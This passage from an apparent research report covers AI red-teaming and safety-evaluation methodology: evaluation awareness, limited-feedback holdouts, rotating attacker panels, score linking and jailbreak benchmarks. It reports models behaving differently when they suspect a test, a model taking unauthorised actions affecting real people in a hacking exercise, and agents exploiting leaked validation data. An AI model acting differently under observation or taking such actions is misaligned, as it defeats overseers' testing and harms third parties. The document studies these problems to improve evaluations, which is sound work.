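| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

In another two-by-two test, Fable 5.2 looks 46 points better than its predecessor with the line, but only 23 points better without it. Awareness of being tested may explain some of those 23 points too, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without being told. peralice tested this line in only one environment over a couple of days, and calls the results very tentative.

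Awareness of being evaluated doesn't always improve a model's score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its score substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions pushing it in opposite directions. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* likewise warns that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there will be no real consequences.

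Two expert teams can look at the same behaviour and disagree about its cause. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated hacking challenge with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being tested.

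Training may itself increase evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a short training run in which awareness rose even though researchers had first removed the examples that showed it. If a model learns to recognise only the known attacker as a test, the gain is reference-specific. But if it also recognises the fresh attacker as a test, the rates for both attackers will fall and the gain will seem to carry over.

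### What an evaluator has to report

For a reader to tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to report at least the following:

- The number of attempts and failures in all four cells of the two-by-two test, with the same prompts, number of tries and judging rule throughout. The rule can change the result. In Franco's study, Fable 5.1 was the weakest model if at least three of the five judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was the weakest if one or two were enough.
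- Where the fresh attacker came from, how the evaluator matched it to the known one, and whether the developer had used it or anything related to it in training or selection.
- The new and old models' results against the strongest attacker currently available.
- How many attempts produced a real attack, how many of those got a reply, and how many replies were harmful, along with each model's refusal rate on harmless requests.
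- How the results change when the prompt gives the model more or less reason to think it is in a test, and how they compare with its behaviour in similar situations in real use.

Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test can't replace the last item. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* analyzed 32,000 runs by six models and found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested.

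## Can limiting the feedback developers receive keep a reference usable for longer?

Publishing detailed results against a fresh attacker helps the developer tune its next model against that attacker. Evaluators can slow this by keeping the attacker secret and revealing less about each result. Most research on limited feedback concerns ordinary test sets, where limiting feedback can protect the test items through thousands of scores. It does much less to stop a developer from tuning to one attacker.

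### A holdout that developers can reuse

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a program called Thresholdout. The developer can study an open set of items freely, but can use the holdout only through the program. For each model the developer submits, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It scores the model on the open set and on the holdout.
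2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the open score, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above it, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added, and takes one unit from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

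Suppose a model resists 80% of the open attacks and 79% of the secret ones. Thresholdout will probably return 80%. If further training raises these figures to 95% and 82%, Thresholdout will return something close to 82% and use up part of the budget.

Because most answers reveal very little about the holdout, the number of models a developer can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of those models overfit the open set.

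Dwork and colleagues tested the program on random data. They generated 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, and split them into an open set and a holdout of equal size. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations on the open set. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets, because the analyst had used the holdout both to choose attributes and to measure the result.

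With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were slightly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout didn't prevent real discoveries.

However, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than their proof requires. The simpler of their two formulas requires more than 8 million holdout items to keep 10,000 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. The experiment is evidence that the method can work with a holdout set of practical size, but the proof doesn't guarantee it at that size.

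### Why differential privacy limits overfitting

Thresholdout's noise provides *differential privacy*, a property that researchers first defined to protect people's records in databases. A method has this property if replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. In the basic definition, the probability can change by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

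The same property limits overfitting because a developer can overfit only by learning which particular items are in the test. Suppose ε is 0.05 across all the answers a developer receives. If the evaluator had replaced one test item with a different item, the developer's chance of ending up with any given model would have changed by at most about 5%. The final model is therefore at most about 5% more likely to pass a test item than a fresh item. If the model passes 60% of fresh items, its expected score on the test is at most about 63%.

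This holds however cleverly the developer uses the answers, provided it has no other access to the test items. But each answer reveals a little, so the evaluator has to add more noise to each one as the number of answers grows. For *k* answers from a test of *n* items, the noise has to be about √*k*/(*n*ε), while overfitting can add an error of about ε. Making these two errors equal gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{k^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

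*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proved that noisy answers can achieve this rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With exact scores, the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*).

### Revealing only clear improvements

The Ladder, a scoring rule Blum and Hardt proposed for machine-learning contests, withholds most scores instead of adding noise. The evaluator sets a margin and publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by more than that margin. Otherwise, the developer sees the previous best score again.

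If the margin is 1 point and the best score so far is 80%, the Ladder reports 80% for a model that scores 80.6%. It reports 81% for a model that scores 81.3%, because it also rounds new scores to a multiple of the margin.

The published score can rise only about 100 times with a 1-point margin, however many models the developer submits. This limits the number of different sequences of feedback the developer could receive, and so the number of models it could build in response. The ordinary bound for models fixed in advance can then cover all of them at once. With the best choice of margin, the error in the best score so far is at most of the order of

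$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own margin, based on how much the new model's results differ from the best model's on individual items. Under the majority-vote attack, its error stayed within the range expected from chance. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality contest, the rankings hardly changed. Only sixth and eighth place swapped in the top ten of the private leaderboard.

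In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether sparse feedback slows progress. They used research agents based on Claude Opus, which developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Some agents saw exact validation scores, while others learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as the others or better.

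One-bit feedback also gives useful guarantees with a validation set of realistic size. With 5,000 validation items and a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the margin of error was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. These agents had plenty of training data, so they needed the validation score only to choose between models. A developer trying to understand a safety failure may need more than one bit of feedback per submission.

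### How the guarantees compare

This table applies the three formulas to a test with 10,000 items and scores from 0 to 1. It leaves out constants, and also logarithms for noisy answers, so it shows how the errors grow more reliably than how large they are.

| Number of scores | Exact scores | Noisy answers | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

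With 10,000 exact scores, the bound on the worst-case error is 1, which gives no information. With the same number of noisy answers, the bound is 0.10. The Ladder's error hardly grows as developers request more scores, but its guarantee covers only the best score so far, while the guarantee for noisy answers covers every model.

The constants in the proven error bounds matter a great deal in practice. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) compares the bounds for noisy answers with those for splitting the test and using a fresh part for each model. Splitting 10,000 items among 100 models leaves 100 items for each, which gives a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. The bounds for noisy answers are better than those for splitting only when both the test and the number of models are large.

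Better proofs may do little to change this for the simplest method, which adds noise to every score. With 5,000 items and up to 50,000 queries, Rogers and colleagues found a strategy that caused errors within a factor of 2.5 of their improved bound. For Thresholdout, their best attack caused far smaller errors than the bound allows, so that bound may be too pessimistic.

In a method called Guess and Check, the analyst supplies an estimate and a margin of error, and a program checks both against a holdout. A correct guess reveals little about the holdout, while a wrong one makes later guesses harder to confirm. In experiments, this method beat splitting the data, even with tests of modest size.

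Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that no efficient method can use a test of *n* items to accurately answer more than about *n*² questions when an adversary chooses each question in response to earlier answers. The adversary uses the answers to work out which items are in the test, then asks a question on which those items are unrepresentative. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A second version drops this assumption and applies even to methods with unlimited computing power, but only if each item has very many attributes.

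The error formula for noisy answers reaches 1 at the same point, when *k* equals *n*². For a test with 10,000 items, that is 100 million questions, far more than a developer is likely to ask. The Ladder avoids the limit because it doesn't have to give an accurate score for every model.

### Several accounts and several scores

The Ladder's protection weakens if a developer can collect feedback through more than one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a safer design that uses one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

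Reporting several scores creates a similar problem. A safety evaluation might score a model separately on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-harm, and readers may weight these differently. A model that doesn't set a record overall can still set one under some weighting, which gives the developer more feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the required test size grows like log *k* if the number of criteria stays fixed, but like √*k* once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log *k*. When *k* is 10,000, log *k* is about 9, so an ordinary set of safety categories might be enough to cause the faster growth, depending on the multiple.

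They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attack submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two language models should answer each prompt, then combined them by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. In the other, it revealed only new records in the overall score. A false winner is a combined rule that came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones:

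| Benchmark | False winners with task scores | False winners with overall records only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 100% | 61% |

Showing developers only overall records helped on all four benchmarks but gave strong protection on just one. Allouah and Duchi say it is still unclear how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

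### Secret copies that retire after use

Researchers who study *streaming algorithms* have found another way to limit what an adversary can learn. A streaming algorithm processes a long list of data while storing only a small summary, for example to estimate how many different people have visited a website. The summary depends on random numbers. Someone who sees the published estimates can choose the next visitors to exploit those random numbers and make the estimate wrong.

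*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) solves this by running many copies of the algorithm with independent random numbers. All the copies process the same data, but only one is active at a time. The published answer stays the same while it is close enough to the active copy's estimate. When the gap gets too large, the algorithm publishes the active copy's estimate, retires that copy and activates the next. The adversary learns almost nothing about a copy until the answer changes, and by then the copy is out of use.

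The number of copies needed is the maximum number of times the answer can change by a set proportion, which the researchers call the *flip number*. A count that grows from one to a million can rise by 10% only about 145 times, so roughly 145 copies would be enough, however many visitors there are.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of copies by combining their estimates. The algorithm keeps its published answer until about half the copies disagree with it, according to a noisy count, then publishes a noisy version of the copies' median. The noise hides each copy's random numbers, so the algorithm can keep using the same copies. The number of copies needed grows with the square root of the number of times the published answer changes.

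If the answer changes 100 times, retiring copies requires 100 of them, while combining copies requires roughly 10, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors can outweigh the reduction. With a list of 10,000 items, a 10% error and a 5% risk of failure, including them raises the number to about 250 copies, ignoring constant factors. Combining copies therefore helps mainly when the answer changes very often.

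### Applying these methods to a secret attacker

An evaluator could use any of these methods with a secret attacker. With Thresholdout, the open set would contain published attacks and the holdout would contain secret ones. With the Ladder, the evaluator would announce a model's resistance to the secret attacker only when it was clearly higher than the previous best. With retiring copies, the evaluator would train 100 secret attackers and retire one each time the published resistance changed.

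All of these guarantees cover chance features of a sample. If the sample is 1,000 prompts from one secret attacker, they limit how far a developer can tune a model to those prompts, but not to the attacker itself. In the earlier example of choosing among 20 models with one attacker, they would cover only the 0.7 points of the winner's lead that came from luck, not the 5.1 points specific to that attacker.

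To get a guarantee about new attackers, an evaluator has to treat each attacker as one item in the sample. With ten attackers and ten submissions, the Ladder's formula gives an error of 0.77, ignoring constant factors, which is too large to be useful.

Retiring attackers has the same limitation if they share a weakness. In streaming, the copies differ only in their random numbers, and each would be accurate on data chosen without knowledge of those numbers. But 100 attackers trained from the same language model may all rely on the same few approaches, just as most successful Go attacks relied on one idea. A defence tuned to the first attacker would then work against the other 99, and the published score would keep rising even though a different kind of attacker could still break the model.

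The median result across several attackers is also a poor fit for safety, because it can look excellent even if four out of ten attackers always succeed.

Another problem with Thresholdout is that it works best for developers who rarely overfit the open set. A developer that trains its model on the published attacks will often have a large gap between its open and secret scores. Each check that finds such a gap would use up part of the budget, so the evaluator would soon have to stop answering.

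Finally, the developer must have no way to learn about the secret attacks except through the published answers. This is hard to ensure when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the attacker's prompts may appear in the logs. A leak can inflate scores. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

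### Why safety teams want fuller results

To fix a safety failure, a team needs to see the attack and the model's reply. A noisy average shows that something went wrong but not why, so the team may waste weeks fixing the wrong thing.

The Ladder is particularly unsuitable for deciding whether to release a model. If the best model so far resists 90% of attacks and the next resists only 70%, the developer still sees 90%. That doesn't matter in a contest, where only the best entry counts, but in a safety evaluation it would hide a serious decline in the model the developer is about to release.

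Thresholdout can also hide failures. With a threshold of 4 percentage points, it will often report a failure rate of zero for a model that fails on none of the open attacks and 3% of the secret ones. Noise of even one percentage point would make it impossible to distinguish a failure rate of 0.05% from one ten times as high.

A reasonable compromise is to use separate attacks for diagnosis and measurement. The developer gets full transcripts for the diagnostic attacks and can train on them. The evaluator keeps the others secret and uses them only occasionally, reporting an accurate score for the model the developer intends to release. This gives up some of the formal protection, but fewer reports give the developer less to learn from.

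Even when feedback is limited, an evaluator who discovers a dangerous failure can't responsibly withhold the details from the developer just to preserve the test. After disclosing them, the evaluator should treat the attack that exposed the failure, and close variants of it, as known to the developer.

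## How should evaluation opponents be rotated, and how can scores stay comparable?

Once a developer knows an attack, the evaluator needs a new one. *Rotation* means replacing some or all of an evaluation's opponents or items on a schedule or by a rule. It limits how long a developer can tune to any one opponent. But evaluators hold a reference fixed so that they can compare scores over time, and rotation breaks that comparison. When the attack success rate falls from one round to the next, the model may be safer, or the new attackers may be weaker.

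A leaked attack can quickly stop being useful. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the company Sangfor runs in production and updates largely automatically. The system starts from at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak or a new kind of harmful request, writes about 4,000 training samples based on them, and retrains the guardrail. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. A leak of a few dozen prompts could therefore make an attacker unreliable as a test within a day, and an evaluator who replaces attackers once a year might use an unreliable one for most of the year.

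### Four ways to rotate opponents

| Design | What it protects against | Main cost | How a developer could still tune to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every opponent on a schedule | Tuning to the last round's opponents, and opponents that have fallen behind | A whole new panel each round, and no direct comparison with old scores | Train on methods that successive panels share |
| Replace a share each round | The same problems, but more slowly | Fewer new opponents, but some of the old ones may have leaked | Train on all the opponents seen so far, since most will return |
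| Draw at random from a secret pool | Preparing for the particular opponents in the next round | A large pool, built before the first test | Collect attacks from its logs until it knows most of the pool |
| Retire an opponent once a developer has trained on it, or once it no longer separates models | Known leaks, and scores stuck near 0% or 100% | Constant monitoring, and replacements at short notice | Train on an opponent without telling the evaluator |

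Replacing the whole panel is the most thorough design, but it gives much less protection if every panel comes from the same language model and the same published methods. New attackers can also be expensive to train, as they were in Go.

Replacing only some of the attackers takes less work, but the average score can greatly understate the failure rate against fresh ones. In the earlier example, the model fails 2% of the time against known attackers and 25% against fresh ones. If the evaluator replaces three of ten attackers, the average failure rate is 8.9%. The evaluator should therefore publish the result for the fresh attackers separately and use the old ones mainly to link the new scores to those from past rounds.

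A secret pool of attackers also becomes less secret with use. Suppose it holds 100 attackers, the evaluator draws ten at random each round, and the developer can recognise their attacks in its logs. The developer will have seen about half the pool after seven rounds and about 90% after 22. Random draws don't keep the pool up to date either, so the evaluator still has to add new attackers.

Retiring opponents works well for leaks the evaluator knows about. A stricter version, used in streaming algorithms, retires secret copies after each published change. Retiring opponents that no longer distinguish between models is riskier, because it changes the score. If five of ten attackers never succeed and the other five succeed 20% of the time, the average is 10%. Dropping the five that never succeed doubles the average to 20%, although the model hasn't changed. The evaluator would also stop checking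 whether later models forget how to resist the old attacks. It's better to remove such attackers from the main score but keep running them, much as a hall of fame keeps past champions.

These designs work best together. An evaluator can replace part of the panel each round with random draws from a secret pool, add new attackers to the pool, and immediately retire any attacker that a developer has seen in detail.

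### How many opponents a panel needs

Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, worked out how many opponents it takes to measure a game-playing program. They define a player's true performance, *G*, as its average result against all possible opponents. The estimate, *Ĝ*, is its average result against *N* opponents drawn at random. If results lie in a range of width *R*, then

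$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{G} - G| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \;\le\; \frac{R^2}{4N\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of being wrong by 0.1 or more. The required number is

$$N = \frac{1}{4 \times 0.05 \times 0.1^2} = 500$$

The number of opponents an evaluation needs to sample doesn't depend on how many are possible. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a sample of 500 is enough both with three choices per move, which allow 59,049 simple strategies, and with four, which allow about 17 billion.

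Few evaluators could build 500 independent attackers, but the bound assumes the worst case, in which half the opponents always win and half always lose. In *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, a later paper, Chong, Tiňo and colleagues use the fact that averages over many opponents roughly follow a normal distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of results between opponents, the number needed for 95% confidence is

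$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

With the 15-point spread between attackers assumed earlier, limiting the error to 10 points requires nine attackers, and limiting it to 5 points requires 35. In practice, the 10-point limit requires about 12, because the evaluator has to estimate the spread from the same small panel. Chong and colleagues used at least 50 opponents in their experiments.

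Comparing two models takes far fewer opponents if both models face the same panel. Chong and colleagues recommend calculating the difference between the two players' results against each opponent, then averaging those differences. This removes the effect of some opponents being stronger than others. In the earlier example of 20 versions of a model, each version's resistance to a particular attacker varied by 4 points around its general level. With plenty of prompts, a shared panel of 14 attackers would measure the difference between two such versions to within 3 points. If each version faced its own panel, the 15-point spread between attackers would raise the number needed to about 190 per panel.

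These formulas require independent, random draws from the opponents that matter, and nobody has a list of all attackers to draw from. A random sample may also contain mostly weak opponents. Chong and colleagues therefore built a second panel by running several large random searches and keeping the best strategy from each. Their evolved players did worse against this panel than against ordinary random opponents. An evaluator could train attackers in several separate runs and keep the best from each.

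A panel large enough to estimate an average can easily miss a rare but dangerous attacker. If 5% of attackers always succeed, a random panel of nine has a 63% chance of including none of them. The panel would need 59 attackers to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### The limits of adding whatever current models fail

A natural way to renew a test is to add the cases that the latest model gets wrong. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied the limits of this approach in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In each round of their theoretical model, developers train a classifier on the current data, people find cases that it gets wrong, and these cases join the data for the next round. The theory optimistically assumes that people can find all kinds of errors, and that developers can always reduce the error on the current mixture of data to some small rate, ε.

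After three rounds, a majority vote of the three classifiers has an error on the order of ε², where ε is the error developers can reach in each round. If ε is 10%, the vote can bring the error down to the order of 1%. Further rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can remain at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are.

The cause is a form of forgetting. If the data consists of ten equal parts from different rounds and developers stop at an error of 10%, a classifier could get every case in one part wrong and still meet the target. In simulations on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that tests reasoning about language, the error levelled off above zero, even though the researchers had removed every case that their original classifier got wrong.

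Mislabelled cases make this worse. No classifier can reliably get randomly labelled cases right, so people keep recording them as failures and adding them to the data. If their share of all cases is larger than ε, they soon make up a substantial part of the data. A safety test could go wrong in the same way if a judge model mistakes some harmless answers for harmful ones, because the evaluator would keep adding prompts that expose the judge's errors instead of the tested model's.

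A more complicated design runs three sequences of three rounds, with each sequence starting from the failures left by the earlier ones, and combines the results. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, or about 0.1% in the example, but requires nine rounds of data collection.

The theory addresses whether new cases lead to better models, not whether the scores are accurate, and its negative result describes a worst case. That result is still a good reason to keep a random sample of ordinary opponents in the panel alongside the hard new ones. If evaluators choose opponents because they beat one model, that model will also look worse than its rivals, as may have happened with OpenAI's prompts for o3-mini.

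### Linking old scores to new ones

Schools have a similar problem, because they can't give the same exam every year. Examiners can repeat a few of last year's questions. If this year's pupils do better on those, they are probably stronger, and the examiners can allow for that when judging whether the rest of the exam was harder. Putting scores from different versions of a test on one scale is called *linking*.

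In this invented example, half the attackers appear in both rounds. The percentages are attack success rates:

| | Old model, round 1 | New model, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common attackers | 40% | 30% |
| Other attackers | 40% (retired after the round) | 50% (new) |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

The attackers used in both evaluations succeeded less often against the new model than against the old one. The averages did not improve, so the new attackers must be stronger than the retired ones.

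To correct for this, the evaluator compares the attackers within round 2. The new attackers' odds of success are 1 to 1 and the common attackers' odds are 3 to 7, a ratio of 2.33. In round 1, the retired attackers did exactly as well as the common ones, so the new attackers are 2.33 times as strong, in odds, as those they replaced. Dividing the new attackers' odds by 2.33 gives 3 to 7, or 30%. On the scale of round 1, the failure rate has fallen from 40% to 30%.

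Now suppose the common attackers leaked and the developer trained on them, so they succeed only 5% of the time, while the new attackers still succeed 50% of the time. The common attackers' odds are now 1 to 19 and the new attackers' odds are 1 to 1, which makes the new attackers look 19 times as strong. Dividing the new attackers' odds by 19 turns their 50% into 5%. The linked score should have been 30%, but the adjustment wrongly extends the developer's gain against the common attackers to attackers it had never seen.

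The mistake also carries over to later rounds. The evaluator has recorded the new attackers as extremely strong, so every later model that faces them gets too much credit. Even the old model would fail about 61% of the time against them, but the faulty scale would convert that to a score of less than 8%, compared with its round 1 score of 40%.

Using several common attackers makes a leak easier to spot. If the failure rate against four of five attackers falls from 40% to 30%, while the rate against the fifth falls to 5%, the fifth has probably leaked. Averaging the log-odds of all five would give a linked failure rate of 22%, but the median would give the correct 30%. The median also fails if most of the common attackers have leaked, so evaluators shouldn't reveal which ones they plan to keep. Errors also add up with each link, so four links in a row, each with an independent standard error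 of 3 points, have a combined standard error of 6 points.

Linking also assumes that a new attacker is stronger or weaker by about the same factor against every model. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports clear exceptions in its benchmark of attacks on AI agents, Security Arena. In a scenario about protecting a password, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 60 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another about false claims of authority, they succeeded in 0 of 60 against Opus and 26 of 60 against Gemini. If an evaluator replaced the password scenario with the authority one, the test would look much easier to pass based on Opus's results and much harder based on Gemini's, so no single correction would work for both.

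### Linking through old models

Evaluators can link scores through old models instead of common attackers, which can leak. In the example, the evaluator would run the old model against the new attackers and measure its 61% failure rate directly. A model whose weights were frozen before the attackers existed can't have been tuned to them, although it may have been trained on similar methods.

The old model has to remain available in its original form, which is easier to ensure with open weights. The evaluator shouldn't use an old model that somebody developed the new attackers against, because those attackers would look too strong. An old model also eventually becomes so weak that every attacker beats it, and then the evaluator can't use it to tell which panel is harder.

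In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues use shared models to link tests of AI capabilities. They give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. With a slope of 1, it scores 88% on a benchmark two units easier. Many models have taken several benchmarks, so the method can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common.

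Tuning can distort this scale too. If a developer tunes its model to a popular benchmark, the method may count part of the gain as greater capability, which makes the other benchmarks used to test that model look harder than they are. Describing a model with a single number also requires a stronger assumption for safety than for capability, given how differently Opus and Gemini did in Security Arena.

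If the predecessor is still available, the evaluator can compare the two models most reliably by running both against the same new panel, which requires no score linking.

### Schemes that renew the prompts

Some evaluators generate new prompts automatically from a known set of attack methods. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used four published methods to turn 200 harmful requests into a large pool of single-turn attacks. They tried these on four small open-weight models, kept the prompts that broke the most models, and tested that set on ten others. An evaluator can renew the set by rerunning the process with different models, attack methods or random choices.

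Choosing the most successful prompts gave an average attack success rate of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the pool. But it made the test worse at telling models apart, because prompts that break nearly every model don't show which one is safer. Zhang and colleagues measure *separability*, the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and it fell from 86.7% of the 45 pairs to 71.1%. Choosing the best prompts for each harmful request separately was a good compromise, with a success rate of 73.3% and a separability of 84.4%.

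Rerunning the process with the same attack methods produces new prompts, which protects against memorised prompts but much less against tuning to the methods.

FAR.AI's leaderboard draws most of its attacks at random from a much larger set. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

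| Model | Universal attacks, random | Universal attacks, expert | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Random draws seem to show fairly well where a model is weak. Across the five areas, random and expert attacks found much the same weak points in Grok and Gemini, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But even if 1,000 draws find nothing, about 0.3% of the combinations could still work, which would be 300,000 attacks out of 100 million.

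The leaderboard can't rank Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, against each other because all four scored zero. If opponents should be retired once they no longer separate models, the leaderboard already needs harder attacks for these developers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks and plan to consider them for later versions. They present the test as a minimum standard and encourage developers to defend against its techniques. That is reasonable for a minimum standard, but a good score will become weaker evidence of resistance to other attacks.

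### Schemes that renew the attackers

Security Arena collected new attackers from people through a competition in March and April 2026, which drew 21 attacker programs and 20 defender programs, all running on the same open-weight model. Participants had ten scenarios for development, and the organisers scored the final programs on 21 others. Attack success rates varied by 23.3 points between attackers and by 26.5 points between defenders, so an evaluator who had used only one of these attackers could have got a very different result.

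In a separate test, Jain and colleagues used three leading models as both attackers and defenders. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, but they also made three times as many attempts, which may account for much of the increase.

They then replayed the successful attacks, which worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials but on a different model in only 11.8%. Evaluators should run the same attacker against every model instead of reusing a list of its past attacks, because the list favours every model except the one it was built against.

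Transfer also depends on which model the attack was developed against. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the same pattern in the public 13-model contest that OpenAI later copied to test GPT-Red. Attacks found against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. When evaluators have to use saved attacks, those found against the most robust models are the better choice.

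Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* combines private tests with recurring public contests. The company keeps the items in its 17 benchmarks secret, and the 19 contests it has run since September 2024 supply new attacks for its tests. In the contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are good for comparing models within the contest but less useful for comparing contests, because the participants and their methods change as well as the models.

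The main constraint on this approach is a shortage of skilled people. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that testing AI agents requires more technical expertise than the early chatbot contests did. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this testing.

Automation could make new attackers much faster to produce. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares the company's automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It reports that the system did at least as well as the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and better in 23. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

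If other evaluators could build such systems, they could search for new attacks on every new model instead of reusing old ones. However, the 24 combinations all come from the same eight questions, and Anthropic built the system, chose the comparison and judged the results. The system is also a single attacker, so if Anthropic trains its classifiers on the system's attacks, a low success rate will have the same weakness as GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red.

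### Who holds the opponents, and who pays

A secret panel protects against tuning only if its holders keep it from the developers they test. In most of these schemes, the holders have some connection to those developers.

| Scheme | Who holds the opponents | Connection with tested developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Distillation | Anyone who runs the published method | Developers can use the method to produce training data |
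| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI, using mostly public techniques | Affected developers received unredacted transcripts |
| Security Arena | The competition's participants and organisers | Developers can train on the scenarios and transcripts, which are now public |
| Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Developers sponsor contests and use its private testing |
| Anthropic's red-teaming system | Anthropic | Anthropic tests its own classifiers |

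Publishing the Security Arena scenarios lets other researchers check the results, but it ends the scenarios' use as a holdout, so the next competition will need new ones.

Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a Gray Swan contest in autumn 2026, which released new scenarios every week. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it offers them a continuous supply of attack findings to use in safety training. If the same participants and methods supply both the training material and the tests, a customer's model may score higher than its general robustness justifies, even if the customer never receives the private benchmark items.

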